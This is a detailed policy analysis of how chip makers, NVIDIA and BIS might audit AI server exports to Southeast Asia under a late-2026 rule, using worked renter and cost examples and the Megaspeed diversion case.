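After ownership and operation comes the list of renters, with each renter's ultimate parent. The November 2026 rule requires a licence once a data centre gives restricted-country companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The figure comes from rounding an H100 to 16,000 TPP:

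12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips ≈ 94 eight-chip servers

With the more exact figure of 15,840, the total is 11.9 million for 94 servers and goes over the limit with the 95th. A seller whose customer is that close to the limit should use the exact figure.

Suppose the Johor company's second site is in Kuala Lumpur and now has 60 servers, most of them from other makers. The company has 244 servers and about 31 million TPP in total, which is too large to rule out a violation on size alone. Its largest renter is a Shenzhen group's Singapore subsidiary, with 50 servers in Johor and 20 in Kuala Lumpur. A Singaporean software company with no Chinese owners rents another 40 servers in Johor and uses 30 of them to train a model for the same Shenzhen group.

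| The Shenzhen group's access | Servers | Chips | Million TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct rental, Johor | 50 | 400 | 6.34 |
| Direct rental, Kuala Lumpur | 20 | 160 | 2.53 |
| Through the software company, Johor | 30 | 240 | 3.80 |
| Total | 100 | 800 | 12.67 |

A seller that checks only the Johor hall and the names on the contracts counts a total of 6.34 million, about half the limit. Adding Kuala Lumpur brings it to 8.87 million. The total exceeds the limit only with the software company's 30 servers, which count because the rule covers computing power that a data centre provides through an intermediary.

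The Kuala Lumpur site counts only if the two sites are "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as data centres that work together as a single whole. If one scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to servers) covers both sites, they probably qualify. If the sites run separately, Johor has 80 of the group's servers, or 10.14 million TPP, and the company needs no licence for them.

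The seller can check some of these facts much better than others:

| Fact | Evidence | Can the seller check it independently? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each server has about 127,000 TPP | The chip's specification | Yes |
| 184 servers in Johor | The sellers' list and a count | Yes |
| 60 servers in Kuala Lumpur | A count, other makers' records | Partly, since rival makers may not share records |
| The sites are linked | Scheduler settings, network plan | On a visit, with the operator's help |
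| The direct renter has a Shenzhen parent | Company registers, the group's accounts | Usually, if the operator gives the renter's real name |
| The direct renter has 70 servers | Contracts, usage logs | Only from the operator's records |
| The software company works for the group | Its contract with the group | Hardly, and the operator may not know either |

The result depends on the software company, which is the hardest to check. The total passes the limit if at least 25 of the company's 40 servers are working for the Shenzhen group. The operator can ask the company for a written statement of who uses them, and can make a false answer grounds for cutting off service. Beyond that, the seller can only judge whether the company's account is plausible, including how a small software company can afford to rent $10 million worth of servers.

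Other Chinese renters may also count toward the total. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the limit as applying to access by "a company", while Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster write "companies", which leaves unclear whether renters are counted separately or together. A careful seller would count all Chinese renters together until BIS says otherwise.

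NVIDIA reportedly lets its cloud partners provide up to 49% of their computing services to Chinese renters. If the Johor company reached that limit, its Chinese renters would have about 119 servers and 15 million TPP. Any operator with more than about 194 H100 servers could keep within NVIDIA's limit and still need a licence from BIS.

### Reading the usage logs

The list of renters is the operator's own account of its business. To test it, the auditor can read the allocation logs, which record which account had which chips and when, and compare them with the bills. Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit. They proposed it before the November 2026 rule, for a future in which the US government might limit how much computing a cloud company sells. They would have the cloud company work out each customer's use from:

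amount of computing = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. If the operator doesn't measure it, the auditor can estimate it from power use or assume a standard figure. Suppose 400 H100s run for 30 days at 60% utilisation. Each can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so together they do about 6 × 10²³ operations in that time.

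That total helps show whether a renter could have trained a large model, but the new rule's limit of 12 million TPP applies to the computing power a renter can use at once. A renter with 80 chips for a 30-day month and one with 800 chips for three days both use 57,600 chip-hours and might get the same bill, but the first has about 1.3 million TPP and the second 12.7 million. The auditor can't tell them apart from a monthly invoice and needs logs with dates and times. A cautious operator would assume that exceeding the limit for three days counts.

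The chip-hours in the logs should also match the hall's electricity use. The 1,472 chips in the Johor racks have about 1.06 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logs account for 700,000 and the electricity meter shows the hall running near full load all month, somebody used about 350,000 chip-hours that no log records. The user might be the company's own engineers or a renter the company left off the list.

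Payment records help uncover accounts held in a false name. If a start-up in Penang rents 50 servers and a company in Shenzhen pays for them, the records will show the payer. But a more careful renter would route the money through Penang first. The logs also cannot show what an account holder does with the results, or whether it has shared its password.

Large renters can also split their work among operators. A Chinese group that rents 90 servers from each of five unrelated operators has 57 million TPP in total, but none of the operators is over the limit. As the law firms describe the rule, this seems lawful unless the sites work together as one pool. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about evasion, suggest that cloud companies share warning signs through a common platform, as banks do to catch fraud. Without one, an operator would see nothing suspicious in its own records.

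### What the audit costs the renters

Usage logs are sensitive even though they contain no models or data. They show who the operator's clients are, how much they spend and when they run their largest jobs. A competitor could use them to guess that a company is about to finish training a new model. Avellar and Grunewald call these audits "relatively invasive" and would limit them to customers above a set amount of use in high-risk places.

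Narrowing the audit makes it easier to evade. If the auditor reads only the accounts that the operator has marked as Chinese, the auditor will miss any Chinese account left unmarked. Leaving out every account with eight chips or fewer would spare many small businesses from the audit, but an operator could split one renter's 800 chips among 100 such accounts. The auditor therefore needs to see at least the name, payer and chip count of every account.

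The seller doesn't need to see all that. An independent auditor could read the logs in the operator's office, take no copies, and tell the seller only the total TPP that restricted-country companies can use and the names of any renters that need explaining. Most renters would probably prefer this to having a copy of the customer list sent to a supplier. It is uncertain whether BIS would accept such a summary, since the rule expects the seller to obtain "sufficient information" about the data centre's own checks and be able to produce it. A seller relying on a summary should at least have the right to obtain the underlying records if BIS asks for them.

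### Megaspeed on paper

Many of these checks are relevant to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys AI servers and rents out their computing power at sites across Southeast Asia. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) cites a December 2025 Bloomberg report that the "once-obscure" company had become the region's biggest buyer of NVIDIA chips.

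Megaspeed's company filings, which Reuters examined in a story that Khaleej Times ran as *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), would have passed a quick check. Its only shareholder is Swiftdata, another Singapore company. The two companies list the same two officers, both Singapore citizens, and Swiftdata has the same address as one of the officers. Reuters' description of the filings includes no Chinese company, but it doesn't identify Swiftdata's owner either.

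The register held one clear hint of Chinese ownership, since it showed that Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023. 7Road is a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors. Megaspeed began as its offshore unit, according to New York Times reporting cited in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. NVIDIA denied in 2025 that Megaspeed had any ties to China. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), took a controlling stake in 2023. If she did so as a private person and ran the company from Singapore, its headquarters may well have been there. If 7Road kept control, Megaspeed was a restricted-country company and needed a licence for its chips wherever it installed them. US investigators have looked into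 the ownership but have not published a conclusion.

The list of directors was also a poor guide to who ran Megaspeed. According to media reports, Alice Huang was managing director for eight months, until late 2023, about when one of the two current officers joined the board. Megaspeed says that she officially left in August 2025. She may therefore have worked there for nearly two years after a search for directors would have stopped showing her name.

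NVIDIA approved Megaspeed within four days, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. That is enough time to search the blacklists and read the company register, but hardly enough to trace the company's ultimate owners or test whether it had a business. Megaspeed's accounts for 2023 show no revenue and $33 million of assets. A year later it had $294 million of revenue and $3 billion of assets.

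The accounts also raise the question of who paid. Megaspeed recorded only $844,555 of spending on investments in 2024, although its assets grew by almost $3 billion. Credit from suppliers or advance payments from customers could explain the difference, and internal documents obtained by Reuters suggest it was customer payments. According to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, the documents record a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both transactions involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese group Alibaba.

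Each comes to about $3.45 million per system, which is roughly the price of a 72-chip rack and far more than that of an eight-chip server. If the systems were 72-chip racks, the deposit covered about the full price of the hardware, and Alibaba's subsidiary was paying for the racks whose computing power it would use. The 440 racks alone would be 88 times the five needed to pass the 12 million limit. But that limit didn't exist in 2024 and 2025, and renting to Chinese companies was widely thought to be lawful. The documents don't name the final users or show that any hardware reached China.

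Published figures for the size of Megaspeed's business vary because they count different things. The New York Times reported a commitment to buy $2 billion of NVIDIA chips within a year. C4ADS linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Reuters' documents record $13.3 billion of contracts for NVIDIA hardware, though contracts do not always lead to deliveries.

### Counting Megaspeed's chips

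The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. NVIDIA put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

In his Senate testimony, Jensen Huang tied the decision to the boxes that Megaspeed would not let NVIDIA inspect. But NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, had told a White House official around August 2026 that the reason was bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. Both accounts may be true. Unlike bad publicity, though, a refused inspection is a red flag that NVIDIA should have recorded at the time, so it matters which came first.

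In mid-November 2025 NVIDIA told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. The following month it said that it had visited more warehouses, where it found the hardware that had been missing, without saying how many chips that was. And a year later Huang said that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of the chips. The main evidence against that statement comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises. It makes three points:

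- NVIDIA gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners, and the count was 50,000 too low.
- NVIDIA told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said that they had no Megaspeed hardware.
- Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after NVIDIA stopped selling to it.

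The 50,000 chips would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers. The shortfall means that NVIDIA's list was wrong, at least when officials received it, not that Megaspeed had lost the chips. An inspector with an incomplete list can truthfully report that every chip on it is present. Huang's statement could be accurate in that sense, or it could refer to a later and better list, but NVIDIA has published neither a list nor the results of its count.

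The two operators may have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed rents space in Malaysia through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and an operator that searched its records for "Megaspeed" might have missed it. The servers might also have moved after the visit. NVIDIA declined to comment on the discrepancy.

The imports after June 2025 are harder to explain. NVIDIA says that its ban is still in force and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but these seem unlikely to account for $787 million of new-generation chips. NVIDIA's ban would not by itself have stopped a server maker or reseller that already had the chips from selling them to Megaspeed, and the published reports don't name the seller. Megaspeed was still an official NVIDIA Cloud Partner in November 2026, so a server maker that checked that status would have been reassured even though NVIDIA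 was refusing to sell to the company.

Any count is also out of date by now. Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to power more than 6,000 H100 servers, to another cloud provider. Any servers Megaspeed had there had to be moved.

### The Shanghai links and the blacklisting

The Gigabyte rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai is in a data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Three things connect the site with Megaspeed. Shanghai Shuoyao, the company that pledged the rack to a bank, calls itself a Megaspeed service provider, though it describes the relationship as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Alice Huang has ties to companies that invested in the project. And in 2024 Megaspeed used an artist's image of the project to show investors its own largest data centre, which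 it said was in a country it did not name.

Other restricted hardware has turned up there. Shanghai Longjie, which has the same parent as Shuoyao, disclosed servers with chips of the H100's generation, and Bloomberg found that Supermicro and Dell had made the servers. It isn't clear whether those shipments had US approval. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site. The links would be enough to make any careful seller ask questions, but they don't show who shipped the servers or from where.

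BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* lists the six as Swiftdata, Apex, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). It is misleading to call all six affiliates of Megaspeed, since Reuters identifies Apex as part of Alibaba. A Commerce official said only that all of them had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules.

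BIS will by default refuse licences to supply these companies. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, objected that BIS had left out a designation, used against Chinese companies, that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. NVIDIA's chips are mostly made in Taiwan. But as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

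The listing is based on a risk of diversion, a lower standard than a court would require. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and its joint statement with Commerce referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

### What Megaspeed and NVIDIA answer

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 23 December 2025 it said there had been "no evidence of any violations concerning the illicit transfer of chips", and that this demonstrated its compliance. An open investigation with no published findings can't demonstrate compliance. In November 2026 the company hired an American law firm to count its NVIDIA chips, according to a Thai news report, PostToday's *Megaspeed ดึงทีมกฎหมายสหรัฐฯ ตรวจสต็อกชิป Nvidia ยันโปร่งใสไร้เอี่ยวจีน* (2026). A proper count would be useful, but the firm would be working for the company under suspicion, and it would need the server makers' sales records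 to know what to look for.

NVIDIA says that it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that it is still investigating. In his written testimony, Huang said he thought NVIDIA had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it suspected of sending them on to China, or of planning to. His statement is narrower than the legal test, under which awareness of a high probability is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also asked on television whether NVIDIA had known its client.

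It is also unclear who at NVIDIA was responsible for knowing. According to The Korea Times, lawmakers said that Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but that Teter told them he was not in charge of it. NVIDIA has since created the post of chief compliance officer. The Justice Department has sent the company subpoenas, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators do not regard it as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

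Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent any chips to China, that a Chinese company controls it, or that its renters used its servers for anything US rules prohibited at the time. Its customers' names and its purchases are much better documented than the present location of its hardware, which Malaysian customs may be able to narrow down. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, a Romanian report, Malaysia's trade ministry says it has never given Speedmatrix a permit to export AI chips, and is working with customs to find out whether some of the chips that entered the country have left.

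## Who should audit, and what to do when servers are missing

NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export-control audits, advises auditors to ask what pressures act on the people who supply their information. End-use certificates, for example, are only the buyer's own account of itself. The same question applies to the auditor. When NVIDIA counted Megaspeed's chips, it was checking a customer it had approved and profited from. An outsider might have reached the same total, but people would have had more reason to believe it.

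### Sellers that check their own customers

The reseller is the cheapest auditor. It has usually met the customer, knows who paid, speaks the language and can drive to the site the same afternoon. An honest reseller can clear up most small puzzles, such as a swapped digit in a serial number, with one phone call. But the reseller may also have lied about the sale. In the invented order of 250 servers, reseller B named the cloud company as the end customer and then sold 40 servers to a dealer, so there would be little point in asking B to audit the sale. Few small resellers are likely to have staff who can run attestation on an AI chip. A maker should collect the reseller's records and have someone else assess them.

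The server maker has the build records, and its engineers know what the inside of the machine should look like. A customer may also let in the technician who repairs its servers when it would turn away a stranger. But the maker loses revenue whenever its audit finds a problem, and its salespeople feel the loss first. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro audit went wrong in this way.

A maker can limit the damage by having its compliance staff choose the inspectors and report to the board instead of the head of sales. It could also take back the commission on any sale that turns out to be a diversion. But it can check only its own machines. A cloud company that buys from three makers would go through three audits, and none of the makers would learn the total computing power it rents to Chinese companies.

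### NVIDIA

NVIDIA doesn't have that last problem, because nearly all the makers use its chips. It can also verify the chips' signatures. And it has more leverage than any server maker, because a cloud company that loses NVIDIA's approval can't simply order the same chips from someone else.

However, NVIDIA earns money from every one of these sales, and it has not always passed on what it knew. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions from four members of Congress on 2 December 2026. According to a House committee's summary, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, he said he may not have told NVIDIA's customers in Southeast Asia about a decision in October 2025 to block sales to Megaspeed. Some of them may therefore have kept selling to it, which could explain how Megaspeed imported $787 million of new chips the following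 month. (The Commerce and Justice departments date NVIDIA's "no sell" decision to June 2025. Nobody has publicly explained the difference.)

The summary also says that NVIDIA asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese companies to comment on planned US government conditions for chip sales to China, and that Teter joined a call with US agencies to present their position. Companies often speak for their customers like this, but it is awkward to do so while also auditing them.

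In a letter dated 1 June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the audit committee of NVIDIA's board whether anyone independent, such as an external auditor, had evaluated the company's export compliance (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also noted that NVIDIA still listed Supermicro as a partner after the indictment.

### BIS

BIS has no sales to lose. It can compare export filings from every seller, and it can fine a company or cut it off from American goods. Its main weakness is a shortage of staff.

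Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, testified to Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the agency's enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for $301 million for enforcement in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $122 million. That would pay for 669 enforcement posts instead of 299, and 65 officials abroad instead of 25. The request for the whole agency was $450 million, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap.

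The overseas staff had already grown. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, when Kessler was asking for 30. But Onni Aarne and Grunewald wrote in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* in March 2026 that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that the agency made about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled products worldwide.

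BIS has also failed to finish some of the checks it approved. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years and found 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not put the Chinese parties on a watch list after an unsatisfactory result. BIS disputed the overall finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, but accepted the recommendations.

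Those figures cover all kinds of goods in a country where visits are unusually hard to arrange, so they are a poor guide to how a visit in Johor would go. But the paperwork afterwards would be much the same. In an earlier audit of end-use checks, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that BIS staff had not submitted inspection evidence to their supervisors for review.

Political pressure may affect BIS more than commercial pressure does. According to the House summary, Kessler gave Teter permission to talk to enforcement officials about their open investigation of Megaspeed. The officials told Teter that sharing such information would be "highly unusual".

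### Independent auditors approved by BIS

Aarne and Grunewald propose that importers of certain goods should have to hire a private audit firm accredited by BIS. The firm would inspect sites at random, look for diversion in other ways and report suspected violations. BIS would approve each firm's audit plan and penalise firms that didn't carry out their plans. Applicants could include accountancy firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers, and new businesses set up for the purpose. They estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and six to fourteen people to run it.

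They calculate that 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year. That is about $3,000 per inspection and 0.005% of what the chips cost.

This depends on most chips being at large sites, which the inspectors would visit more often. If visits fall at random, a site needs an average of three in six months to have a 95% chance of at least one, because:

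1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%

Seventy inspections a month is 420 in six months, enough to inspect 140 sites three times each. If a million chips were spread evenly over those sites, each would have about 7,000 chips, or nearly 900 eight-chip servers. Checking the same number of chips at small cloud companies would take many more visits.

A bigger objection is that the importer would choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor that reports missing servers may lose that client, and others, to a more lenient firm. The threat of losing accreditation discourages lenient audits, but only if BIS finds out about them. BIS could assign auditors to importers instead of letting them choose, and repeat a small share of each firm's inspections without warning. Barring server makers from auditing their own customers would also make sense, since accrediting them to do so would bring back the original conflict of interest.

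No accreditation system exists yet, but BIS is now in a better position to start one. Aarne and Grunewald suggested introducing the audits through licence conditions or a licence exception, and under the November rule BIS has licences in Southeast Asia to which it can attach them.

| Auditor | Access to the site | Income from the sale | Skill | Number of inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
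| Reseller | Often good, through the customer relationship | Yes, and it may be the diverter | Knows the customer, rarely the chips | Few, but nearby |
| Server maker | Through its contract or repair visits | Yes | High for its own machines | Enough for its largest customers |
| NVIDIA | Through partner terms | Yes, from every maker | High for chips, weaker on who rents them | Could pay for many |
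| Accredited auditor | Through a licence condition | None from the servers, but a fee from the importer | Good with records, needs training on chips | Could grow with the market |
| BIS | Needs the host government's consent | None | Strong on law, uneven on follow-up | One officer for the region in March 2026 |

The server maker can supply the list and an engineer to open the machines, while an outside auditor picks the sample and signs the report. BIS can repeat some visits and take over when a customer refuses. Until BIS accredits auditors, a maker can hire an outside firm itself. Its board should choose the firm and agree the fee before the visit, so that payment doesn't depend on the result.

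### What it would cost to audit 50 customers

Suppose a maker wants to audit 50 customers once: 25 in Malaysia, 10 in Singapore, 8 in Thailand and 7 in Indonesia. Each customer has 200 eight-chip servers, worth $250,000 apiece, in one hall. Two inspectors travel from Singapore to each site. On the first day they read all 200 labels. On the second they run attestation on 51 randomly chosen servers, a sample large enough to give about a 95% chance of noticing if 10 are missing.

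The daily rate is based on BIS's budget request. An extra $179 million for 370 posts is about $484,000 per post a year, or $2,200 for each of 220 working days. That includes equipment and other overheads, so it is high for a junior inspector, though a large accountancy firm might charge more. The remaining figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconciling sales records | 5 staff-days per customer | $550,000 |
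| Checking owners, operators and renters | 3 staff-days per customer | $330,000 |
| Visits | 2 inspectors for 2 days each | $440,000 |
| Travelling time | 2 inspectors for 1 day each | $220,000 |
| Reports | 2 staff-days per customer | $220,000 |
| Fares and hotels | $1,500 per inspector per visit | $150,000 |
| Interpreters and local lawyers | $2,000 per visit | $100,000 |
| Second visits | 10 of the 50 customers | $182,000 |
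| Total | 860 staff-days | $2,192,000 |

The servers are worth $2.5 billion, so the audits cost about 0.09% of their value, or roughly $44,000 per customer. Doubling the daily rate raises the total to $4.1 million, or 0.16%. Audits cost much more relative to the servers' value when customers are small. If each customer had only 20 servers, inspectors would save one day per visit, and the total would fall only to about $1.9 million, or 0.8% of those servers' value.

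This estimate is about eleven times Aarne and Grunewald's per chip, mostly because it includes the desk work of tracing records and investigating renters, and because the sites are smaller. Their figure is closer to the price of a quick visit.

Even the higher figure is small compared with what a seller could lose. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for exporting without a licence. This was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). On a $50 million sale, the maximum would be $100 million, so a $44,000 audit would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a penalty by about 1 in 2,300. The case for an audit is weaker for a seller with no red flags, because it isn't liable for its customer's resale.

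The 860 staff-days would take four people a year, or BIS's one officer in the region nearly four years working on nothing else.

### The first days after a discrepancy

BIS rates each post-shipment verification as favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Favorable" means the end user is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the customer was uncooperative or nobody could find the goods. BIS's specialists have to follow up on both unfavorable and unverified checks, for example by adding the customer to a watch list. A private auditor should do the same, because otherwise a customer can avoid a bad result by keeping the inspector out.

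In the invented order, 40 servers went to a dealer in Kuala Lumpur, and six more are supposedly at a second site, where staff can't produce a receiving log. The inspector should first secure evidence that might soon disappear by photographing the empty slots, copying the rack map and asking the landlord to keep its camera footage and delivery records. Many camera systems record over old footage after a few weeks. The maker should also keep its own emails with reseller B, including any that embarrass its sales team.

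Next, the maker asks for a written explanation by a deadline. If the six servers really are at the second site, they can respond to an attestation request on a live video call, so 48 hours is reasonable. Reseller B may need a week to find the dealer's invoice and the name of the dealer's buyer. The maker should say in advance what evidence it would accept. An invoice alone wouldn't be enough, because the maker still needs to see the machines. One short extension is fair, but a customer that asks for a third probably needs the time to find substitute servers.

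The maker should stop new shipments to the cloud company and reseller B while it waits. It can keep supporting the 184 servers that the inspectors found in Johor.

The maker should also look for other customers that share a director, address, bank account, freight company or reseller with the ones involved. In this case it would start with everything reseller B has sold in the past two years. If the maker decides to stop supplying a company, it should tell its distributors and NVIDIA promptly, or the company may buy the same servers from someone else. The message can say that the maker has stopped supplying the company without accusing it of smuggling, which the maker may not be able to prove.

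### Repairs and updates for diverted servers

If the dealer admits that the 40 servers are in Shenzhen, General Prohibition 10 bars the maker from repairing them or supplying parts without a licence. Phone advice on getting one running again would probably count as servicing too.

It is less clear when an update counts as servicing. A maker that prepares new firmware for one of the 40 servers is servicing that server, but a maker that puts a file on a public website for all its customers may not know which machines will install it. Many makers can, however, recognise a machine by its serial number when it requests an update. A maker with the 40 serial numbers on file should block updates to those servers, because BIS could treat a decision not to check as self-blinding.

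Even a maker trying to fix the problem could violate the prohibition by taking the servers back, because it restricts buying, moving and storing them. The maker should therefore ask BIS before arranging a return. A maker that only suspects diversion may already have "knowledge" in the legal sense, and would be wise to suspend support for the missing serial numbers as soon as the explanation starts to look false.

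A case against Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, shows how early the prohibition can apply. Cadence's lawyers had found signs that one customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List, and had worked to end the relationship. But Cadence then exported to another company associated with the university, and BIS said those exports violated General Prohibition 10, according to Miller & Chevalier. The lawyers' knowledge counted against the whole company, and dropping one customer didn't help while Cadence kept supplying a related one. Cadence admitted 61 violations and paid $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures.

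BIS can soften the effect on hardware that is already installed. When it reminded exporters on 31 May 2026 about the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, it also said that firms could keep operating chips they had already bought, according to *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls. Permission to operate a chip doesn't obviously include permission to repair it, and a smuggler's customer in Shenzhen is in a different position from a subsidiary that bought openly.

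### Reporting to BIS

A seller that finds a customer's violation can report it to BIS without admitting fault. If it named the customer in a licence application and then learns that the name was false, it has to correct what it told BIS. Otherwise the report is mostly voluntary. Reporting still helps an honest seller, because it shows what the seller knew and when, and BIS may be able to trace the servers beyond the last invoice.

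A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report of its own possible violation. In the invented order, the maker would have to consider one if its sales manager had shipped despite knowing that reseller B dealt with brokers. BIS can reduce the penalty for a company that discloses. Mondaq (2026) reports that the engineering company Exyte disclosed its violations and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum was over $5 million. The German company Bosch still paid about $36 million after disclosing, but the Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges, citing the disclosure as one reason.

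These two cases don't show how much credit a typical company gets, since companies may be more willing to disclose honest mistakes than deliberate schemes. But the argument for disclosing is stronger for AI servers than for most goods, because a seller can't count on a smuggled server going unnoticed. It can turn up years later in a Chinese loan document with its serial number, as the Gigabyte rack did.

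### Stopping a region or checking each customer

In late November 2026 NVIDIA took a much broader approach. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that NVIDIA would not let their servers ship, whether or not anyone suspected them. The Financial Times' sources, in the story CNA ran, could not say whether the halt was temporary. Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático*, citing the Wall Street Journal, said shipments should resume once NVIDIA had tightened its review of partners in the region. Indian Defence News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) quoted a source who said there was a way to release the delayed orders, but gave no date.

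The halt changed less than it seemed to for many buyers, because the November rule already required a licence for their servers. It did go further than the law for buyers covered by the exemption for American companies.

It is sometimes unclear whether the exemption applies. Firmus Grid, a cloud company that NVIDIA has invested in, plans two data-centre projects in Malaysia for OpenAI and has agreed to rent computing power in the region to Meta. The exemption might cover those servers if BIS counts the American renter as the end user, but if it counts Firmus, they probably need a licence unless Firmus has an American parent.

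There is a good argument for stopping all deliveries first. NVIDIA doesn't have a reliable list of who ends up with its chips, so it can't immediately tell honest customers from the others. A review that lets deliveries continue also gives smugglers time to rush shipments through, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did in spring 2025.

But a halt does nothing about the servers that have already arrived, and could make them harder to audit. A maker's main threat against a customer that refuses an inspection is to cut off its supply. If supply has already stopped for everyone, the customer loses nothing more by refusing. The servers it already has are also worth more when nobody can buy new ones, which makes selling them to China more tempting.

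Lawful buyers and their lenders also bear most of the cost. Suppose a cloud company has borrowed $50 million at 10% to pay for 200 servers. Each month of delay costs it about $417,000 in interest, more than nine times the estimated price of an audit. Bankers who had agreed to finance Aolani, a Singapore company planning to serve ByteDance, have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit. The halt is only part of the reason, because the new rule itself threatens Aolani's plan to rent to a Chinese company.

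Sellers lose much less, since American technology companies want more chips than they can get and NVIDIA can send the servers to them. This may also explain why distributors have been stricter than the law requires. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, distributors have reportedly told customers that they will not sell to any company that rents computing power to Chinese businesses, even if the amount rented is far below the rule's limit.

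BIS took the opposite approach the same week and put one company, Megaspeed, on the Entity List, as Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* noted. Listing one company spares its honest competitors, but BIS took about two years from the start of the investigation to list Megaspeed, and the people behind a listed company can start another one.

NVIDIA could combine the two by releasing customers from the halt one at a time. American companies that qualify for the exemption could go first, followed by customers that have a licence and pass an audit of their installed servers. This would give customers a strong reason to let the inspectors in. On the assumptions above, 20 inspectors could audit all 50 customers in about two months.

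In March, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren had asked for a government version of the halt. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they called for an immediate pause and review of all active licences for advanced NVIDIA chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, until BIS had checked the end users in person. The pause would have missed most of the trade with Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which needed no licence at the time.

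The pause would affect much more of the trade now, but it could last for years if BIS, with one officer in the region, had to make every visit itself. The senators' second request is more practical. They wanted future licences for Southeast Asian intermediaries to include binding commitments about the end user that an independent party could audit, and they wanted BIS to revoke a licence automatically after a verified breach. That is close to what Aarne and Grunewald propose, and private auditors could do most of the auditing.

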